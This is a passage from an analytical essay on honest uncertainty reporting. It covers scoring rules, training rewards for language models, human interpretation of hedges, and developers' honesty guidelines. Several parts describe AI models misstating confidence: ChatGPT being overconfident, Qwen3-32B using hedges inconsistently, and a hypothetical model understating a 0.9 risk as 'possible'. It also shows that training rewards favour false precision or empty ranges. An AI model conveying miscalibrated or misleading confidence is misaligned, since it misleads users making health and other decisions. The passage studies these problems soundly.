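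But the coin toss doesn't affect whether the drugs interact. Averaged over the toss, the penalty for the honest range is 0.091 if they interact and 0.541 if they don't, the same as under the first failed score, and the midpoint again does better in both cases. Honesty is best only for a forecaster who lets the selected rule determine which probability to use in judging the penalty. Someone who uses 0.725 whichever rule is selected would report 0.725. The proof is correct under its definition of the forecaster's preferences, but an evaluator would need evidence that real forecasters have them. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

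### The same problem for distributions

Distributions over probabilities are no easier to reward, because only the mean matters for a single event. Suppose one forecaster's belief about the chance of an interaction follows Beta(7,3) and another's follows the narrower Beta(70,30), which has the same mean of 0.7. If $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ are the penalties for a report $q$ when the drugs do and don't interact, both forecasters expect a penalty of

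$$0.7\,S(q,1) + 0.3\,S(q,0).$$

Any report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no score based on a single outcome can make honest reporting the only best choice for both. Unlike the theorem about ranges, this argument doesn't require continuity.

Averaging the Brier penalty over the reported distribution gives $(m-y)^2 + s^2$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. As with the ends of a range, the forecaster does best by putting all the weight on the mean. An evaluator could reward spread to correct this, for example by subtracting $0.2s$ from the penalty. Since $s^2 - 0.2s$ is lowest at $s = 0.1$, both forecasters would then report a standard deviation of 0.1, even though their true standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05.

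The evaluator can tell the two forecasters apart by asking about several events that share the same unknown chance. If two patients have the same chance of an interaction, the probability that both have one is 0.509 under Beta(7,3) and 0.492 under Beta(70,30). The evaluator can score this forecast and the forecast for one patient with an ordinary Brier penalty, and together the two probabilities determine both parameters of the Beta distribution. Because 0.509 and 0.492 are close, it would take many pairs of patients to detect dishonesty reliably. The method also requires the forecaster to have a definite distribution, so it doesn't work for one with an imprecise belief.

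### Rewards in training

A developer who trains a language model to state ranges faces these problems directly. Training favours whatever earns the highest average reward. Suppose that the model makes many claims that it can't tell apart, and that 70 per cent of them are true. The best report then depends on the reward as follows:

| Penalty used in training | Best report |
|---|---|
| Average of the Brier penalties at the two ends | exactly 0.7 |
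| Brier penalty at a randomly selected end | exactly 0.7 |
| Brier penalty at the midpoint | any range centred on 0.7 |
| Losing and missed bets, with losing bets counting double | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| Interval score with $\alpha = 0.2$, applied to the yes-or-no outcome | 0 to 1 |
| Brier penalty at the best point | 0 to 1 |

The first two push the model towards false precision and the last two towards empty ranges. A reward for passing the test of imprecise calibration would also allow empty ranges, because they always pass. Scoring the midpoint is the least harmful of these if the developer only needs a good single probability, but training would then leave the range's width to chance or habit. The bet-based penalty produces a moderate range, but the developer's weights determine its width.

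None of these penalties can teach the model to show how much evidence it has. If a share $f$ of the claims in a group is true, the average penalty for a report is $f$ times its penalty when the claim is true plus $1-f$ times its penalty when the claim is false. Two groups with the same $f$ therefore have the same best reports, even if the model has excellent evidence about one group and almost none about the other. Reinforcement learning can use rewards that don't vary smoothly, but it has the same limitation.

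The developer therefore needs to reward the model for something other than single outcomes. Following Fröhlich and Williamson, the developer could train it on groups with different known rates and many possible decisions, and penalise it for the worst group. The developer could also use the bags of coloured balls described earlier and score the stated range against the true proportion of red balls. The interval score suits this task because the proportion can take any value from 0 to 1. If all proportions are equally common in training and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the best range after seven red balls in ten draws is about 0.49 to 0.83. After 700 red balls in 1,000 draws, it is about 0.68 to 0.72.

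These ranges summarise a precise distribution over the proportion, so they aren't strictly imprecise beliefs, but users can learn from them how much evidence the model has. Researchers would still have to test whether a model trained on bags also gives wider ranges when it has little evidence about a drug interaction, where the developer has no true proportion to score against.

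## Experiments on listeners and the conditions for an honest vague report

Even if a developer trained a model to report its beliefs truthfully, a user who read "likely" could still infer a different probability from the model's. Psychologists have studied this problem with human speakers, and some have compared ways of presenting a hedge.

### Readers and the US intelligence scale

US intelligence analysts follow a standard called ICD 203, which gives each of seven hedges its own range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed eight sentences from published intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. The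 other groups could also see the official ranges, by clicking a link to a table, by hovering over the word, or in brackets beside it. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

The main score was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, as a share of their combined span. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60 to 85 per cent, that range overlaps the official one by 20 points out of a combined span of 30, which gives a score of 67 per cent. Ranges that don't meet get a negative score.

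| Format | Average overlap | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores understate how well readers understood the words. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 65 to 75 per cent scores only 40 per cent, although every value in that range agrees with the standard. Readers' best guesses are a fairer measure, but they still show a lot of misunderstanding. About four in ten fell outside the official range when readers saw only the words, and nearly one in five did even when the range appeared next to the word.

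The link to the table and the mouse-over helped little, partly because most people ignored them. Only 47 per cent of the table group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used these features at least once, overlap was only 44 per cent for the table and 49 per cent for the mouse-over.

Readers also disagreed more about negative hedges. Their best guesses had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". A number is therefore especially useful beside a negative hedge.

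Wintle and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which best guesses agreed with the scale 21 per cent of the time without guidance and 30 per cent with ranges in brackets. These figures may be lower because the IPCC's categories overlap. "Likely" means above 66 per cent and "very likely" above 90 per cent, so a 95 per cent chance is both, but a reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90.

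Both experiments measured interpretation. Participants in the ICD 203 study said what they thought the authors meant, but their answers don't show whether they believed the authors or would have acted differently if given a number.

### Decisions from words and from numbers

Words do better in experiments on decisions. Wallsten and Budescu describe one in which people bid for lotteries whose chances appeared as numbers, as graphics or in words the bidders had supplied themselves. With numbers they won 1.2 per cent more and lost 4.7 per cent less, but the bids were almost the same. In a follow-up, one person described the chances and another bid, and words and numbers led to the same average bids and expected gains. In a more realistic version, sports writers and sportscasters forecast events in basketball games, and students ranked gambles using only those forecasts. The students did equally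 well with verbal and numerical forecasts.

People who interpret words so differently can decide equally well partly because, in many decisions, small errors in probability make little difference to the expected result. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar with a probability of 0.7, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a dollar. A listener who buys whenever the price is below 70 cents expects to gain 24.5 cents. A listener who takes the probability to be 0.6 or 0.8 still expects to gain 24 cents, because the mistake changes the decision only at prices near 70 cents, where a bad purchase or a missed one costs little.

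Averages can also hide differences between listeners. Wallsten and Budescu report that decisions varied somewhat more with words than with numbers. They suggest that people act on a value near the centre of a word's meaning, so errors in the two directions roughly cancel. Even if errors cancel on average, they can still harm individual patients.

Stating chances in words can also change which information people focus on. In two experiments, people ranked gambles in which larger prizes came with lower chances. When the chances were in words, the rankings followed the prizes, and when they were in numbers, the rankings followed the chances. The two groups did equally well overall, but the researchers had designed the gambles so that following the prizes was right in half the sets and following the chances in the other half. Outside the laboratory, one strategy may work better than the other.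 An 80 per cent chance of $10 is worth $8 on average and a 20 per cent chance of $30 is worth $6, so someone who focuses on the prize when the second gamble is called "unlikely" will choose the gamble that is worth less.

Another exception is questions with more than two possible outcomes. When people estimated how often an event would occur in 100 trials, words and numbers worked equally well with two outcomes, but words did worse than numbers with four. Many questions that users ask chatbots have more than two plausible answers.

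### Giving words and receiving numbers

People tend to prefer words when they speak and numbers when they listen. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65 per cent preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, and 70 per cent preferred to receive other people's in numbers. Thirty-five per cent had both preferences, and almost none preferred to give numbers and receive words. Students who favoured words found them easier, more natural and more personal, while those who favoured numbers wanted precision. Speakers were more willing to use numbers when they had solid evidence or when the occasion mattered. Ulmer and colleagues add that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers, particularly when the consequences are serious.

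Some reasons for preferring words don't apply to a chatbot, which can write "70 per cent" as easily as "likely". Words can still help it avoid sounding too precise, but so can a range such as "60 to 85 per cent", which also gives the listener numbers.

### Five conditions for honesty

In a vague report, the speaker chooses a word for a belief, and the listener infers a belief from the word. The report can fail because the word doesn't fit the speaker's belief, because it fits but leaves out something the speaker knows, or because the listener interprets it differently. Listeners also need some way to learn how the speaker uses the word and to check it. These requirements give five conditions for an honest vague report.

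**The hedge must match the speaker's confidence.** A model that writes "almost certainly" when its confidence is 0.5 breaks this condition, even if the claim is true. A model that is confident but wrong can still meet it, because it is mistaken rather than dishonest. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in only 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer. These figures show serious overconfidence, but they don't establish dishonesty without a measure of the model's confidence.

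**The hedge is no wider than the evidence warrants.** Suppose a model estimates a 90 per cent chance of a drug interaction and tells a patient that an interaction is "possible". The statement is true, but according to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42 per cent. Suppose also that an interaction would do the patient 10 units of harm and a safer drug would do 5. A patient who takes "possible" to mean 42 per cent expects 4.2 units of harm from the first drug and keeps taking it. At the model's estimate, the expected harm is 9 units, so the true statement has left the patient 4 units worse off on average than the safer drug would have.

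The statement misleads because listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be informative, an expectation the philosopher Paul Grice made part of a general account of conversation. A speaker who believed the chance was 0.9 could have said "very likely", so a listener takes "possible" as evidence of a weaker belief. "Possible" would have been reasonable if the model had only two small, contradictory studies and couldn't narrow the chance any further.

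The bets described earlier can help show whether a wide range is justified or evasive. Someone who reports a range of 0.3 to 0.95 but would pay 80 cents for a dollar ticket isn't acting on the low end of that range. Developers would have to look for such mismatches directly, because no ordinary score based on single outcomes rewards an honest range more than every other range.

**The listener will read it roughly as meant.** The US National Weather Service let its forecasters use "chance" only for a 30 to 50 per cent probability of rain. But when weather forecasters interpreted "chance" in medical statements, they took it to mean 39 per cent on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18 per cent for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that meanings can't be set by rule. A doctor who used "chance" to mean 40 per cent would be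 roughly understood about the ankle but badly misunderstood about the flu shot.

Listeners also tend to place other people's hedges closer to 0.5 than the speakers intended. A speaker who assigns a probability of 0.9 might therefore say "almost certain", expecting listeners to end up near 0.9. That would satisfy this condition but break the first one, because the phrase overstates the belief in the speaker's own vocabulary. The speaker can satisfy both conditions by adding a number.

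**The speaker uses the hedge the same way across topics.** Models often don't. Qwen3-32B, for example, was more confident when it said "possibly" about school science than when it said "probably" about hard facts. People are inconsistent too, for social reasons. Someone who is sure that a colleague has misread a paragraph may politely say "you might have misread this". If a chatbot softens its criticism in this way but uses "might" literally about medicines, its users can't learn from experience what the word means. Even consistent use doesn't guarantee that listeners will understand, as with the doctor who always says "chance" for 0.4.

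**The speaker can give a range when asked.** Suppose a model says that an interaction is likely and gives 60 to 85 per cent when the user asks what that means. If it gives 20 to 40 per cent for the same claim in a new conversation, with no new evidence, it wasn't using "likely" to report a settled view. A speaker with no evidence can still meet this condition by answering "anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent". Many honest people would struggle to give any range, so not every failure to give one is dishonest. The condition is useful mainly because it lets others check the first two.

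### What counts as a false hedge

A hedge is false, in the plainest sense, when it doesn't fit the speaker's belief. How a word's meaning is represented determines when that happens. Take a speaker who believes 0.55 and says "likely", with the four invented representations from the drug example:

| Representation of "likely" | When the hedge is false | Result for a belief of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate 0.7 | The belief is further from 0.7 than an agreed margin | False if the margin is below 0.15 |
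| Interval 0.6 to 0.85 | The belief lies outside the interval | False |
| Trapezoidal membership function | Falsehood is a matter of degree: 1 minus the membership degree | False to degree 2/3 |
| Beta(7,3) | The belief lies in an agreed tail of the curve | Not false if the tail is the lowest 5 per cent, because 15 per cent of the area lies below 0.55 |

Someone has to choose a margin for the point estimate and a tail for the distribution. For the interval, that choice is already made in setting its ends. If the belief itself is imprecise, the interval also needs a rule for how much of the belief must fall inside it. A belief of 0.5 to 0.7 only partly fits "likely", so the hedge is false if the whole belief must lie inside the interval and acceptable if an overlap is enough.

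The results for "possible" at a belief of 0.9 are just as mixed. A point estimate of 0.42 makes the hedge clearly false. An interval from 0.17 to 0.89 also makes it false, but the belief is only 0.01 above its upper end. With membership functions, the result depends on the person, because some people's curves for "possible" rise towards 1 and others fall. In the logical sense of the word, where anything above 0 is possible, the hedge is true.

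A published scale can specify whether "likely" has an upper limit, but scales differ. An analyst who assigns a claim a probability of 0.95 and calls it "likely" breaks the rules of ICD 203, which caps the word at 80 per cent, but follows those of the IPCC, which sets no upper limit. The reader may be misled in the same way under either scale. A standard of honesty that prohibited only false hedges would therefore miss much of the harm from understatement, so the second and third conditions are needed.

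### Published scales, brackets and plain ranges

A published scale helps with the fourth condition because evaluators can check a model against the same rule on every topic. It does little for readers unless the numbers appear in the text. If a chatbot linked to a table defining its hedges, most readers would probably not open it, just as most participants never opened the ICD 203 table.

Ranges in brackets have the best experimental support of these formats, but an official range can hide what the speaker knows. A model that is sure the chance is 70% and writes "likely (55–80%)" reports a wider range than its evidence supports. If the model's own range is 75–85%, that range crosses the border between "likely" and "very likely", and neither official range fits. The model could instead put its own range in the brackets, as in "likely (75–85%)". This is the most promising format for important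 claims, although Wintle and colleagues tested only the official ranges.

Analysts may dislike numbers at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its hedges from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted because the figures might look like the results of scientific calculations, but they got used to the numbers. The head of the trial reported that analysts paid more attention to their judgements.

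A numerical range without a verbal phrase is shorter and already satisfies the fifth condition. But it lacks the slant of a phrase such as "a small chance", and it doesn't show which values in the range are more plausible. Readers may also take its ends as firm limits.

### Less specific claims without a hedge

A speaker can also be vague about the answer instead of the probability. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) have a model make a less specific claim, stated firmly, when it is uncertain. For example, a model uncertain whether the largest US city is Los Angeles or New York could answer that the city is on the coast.

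The method samples 100 answers to the question. A language model groups them by meaning, and the system counts the answers in each group. The system starts a set with the most common answer and adds the groups closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that should be true if any answer in the set is right and false otherwise.

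Suppose 45 of 100 samples are Los Angeles, 30 are New York and 25 are Chicago. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the system answers "Los Angeles". With a threshold of 70 per cent, it adds New York to reach 75, and the answer becomes "a coastal city". With a threshold of 80 per cent, it would also have to include Chicago, and the answer would be vaguer still. When the system chooses which answers to add, closeness in meaning matters more than frequency, because an arbitrary set of answers is hard to describe naturally. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016.

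The researchers choose the threshold with questions whose answers they know. For each threshold, they assume that the error rate exceeds a chosen limit, and they accept the threshold only if the data make that assumption implausible. For example, if the true error rate were at least 0.5, a standard bound says that the chance of seeing an error rate of 0.44 or less on 500 questions would be at most

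$$e^{-2 \times 500 \times (0.5-0.44)^2} = e^{-3.6} \approx 0.03.$$

An observed rate of 0.44 would therefore be good evidence that the threshold keeps errors below the limit, while 0.46 would not, because the bound rises to 0.20. Jiang and colleagues use a tighter version of this test. The guarantee holds on average for new questions of the same kind, so it doesn't apply to each claim or topic separately.

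They tested the method with Llama3-8B, a small model, on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. GPT-4o wrote the less specific claims. As the threshold rose, more of the claims were true, but they became steadily less informative by a separate measure. The usual alternative is to answer only when the model is confident. That approach did much worse on SimpleQA, where the model was seldom confident, and gave less steady gains on Natural Questions.

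With vague enough answers, the small model was right more often on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2 per cent. The comparison favours the small model, since GPT-4o had to give specific answers. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the small model first answered Kiev, which is wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, and only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

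The claims matched their sets fairly well. For 53 questions, one of the researchers marked every sampled answer that fitted a claim. Of the marked answers, 81 per cent belonged to the intended set, and the researcher marked 91 per cent of the answers in that set. Because sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, the team also trained Llama3-8B on about 3,800 examples to rewrite claims directly. The trained versions wrote more accurate statements in biographies as the required confidence rose, whereas the untrained model didn't reliably follow the instruction.

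An unhedged claim avoids the problems of misread and inconsistent hedges, but it has to be very probably true. On SimpleQA, even the vaguest claims were right no more than about half the time. Stating them firmly conveys far more confidence than that accuracy supports, so the first condition requires either a much stricter limit on errors or a hedge as well. The rewriting also discards information, since a user who reads "a coastal city" doesn't learn that the model's best guess was Los Angeles.

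The method suits questions about places, dates and amounts, which have useful answers at several levels of detail. It can't help much with a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs interact, because the only less specific answer is "yes or no", which is vacuous. Jiang and colleagues leave the method's effects on people's decisions to future work.

### The case for numbers and the case for words

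The case for numbers is stronger than the case for words when a decision depends on the probability. Most listeners want numbers, readers understand hedges better when numbers accompany them, and evaluators can compare numbers with outcomes without first deciding what a word means. A numerical range can also show how imprecise a belief is.

The case for expressing probabilities in words is better than decision theorists have often assumed. Decisions based on words are, on average, about as good as those based on numbers, and a speaker who has only a rough sense of the chance may have no number to report. Ulmer and colleagues warn that people with poor numeracy may misinterpret numbers, and that a machine's numbers in particular can seem too precise. Listeners take an unrounded figure such as 52 per cent as exact, so a model with a rough belief should write "about 70 per cent" or give a range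 rather than write "73 per cent".

Vague words may even benefit a group, because listeners who interpret a forecast differently act differently, which makes it more likely that at least some of them succeed. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment that supported this idea. If a chatbot told every driver in a city that one road had a 60 per cent chance of being clear, they might all take it. Vaguer wording might spread them out, but this is a poor solution because the drivers who misread the forecast haven't agreed to take the worse road.

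For a passing remark about a film, "probably" is enough. For a drug interaction, the word should come with the model's own range.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents treat uncertainty as part of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to avoid deliberately vague answers. It also counts technically true statements meant to create a false impression as deception. The honesty properties Mowshowitz lists in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* include "calibrated", "transparent" and "non-deceptive".

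These rules cover the first condition and most of the second. A model that says "possible" when it assigns a probability of 0.9 conveys too little confidence, even if it does so out of habit, and a ban on deception alone would miss that case. The rules are also relevant to the third condition, since the confidence a sentence conveys depends on its readers, but a general instruction doesn't specify how readers interpret "possible".

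OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That clearly covers the first condition. It covers the second less clearly, because a model that assigns a claim a probability of 0.9 and calls it "possible" has truthfully admitted to being uncertain. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. This gives the model a reason to prefer wording that users will understand and to supply a range when they ask.

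An earlier update, dated August 18 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. A hedge can help reduce that harm only if users interpret it roughly as intended.

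General principles like these don't establish what "likely" should mean or whether it should mean the same in chemistry as in history. A developer could address the fourth condition by publishing a range for each hedge and testing the model against it topic by topic. It could address the fifth by checking each hedge against a range the model gives in a separate conversation.
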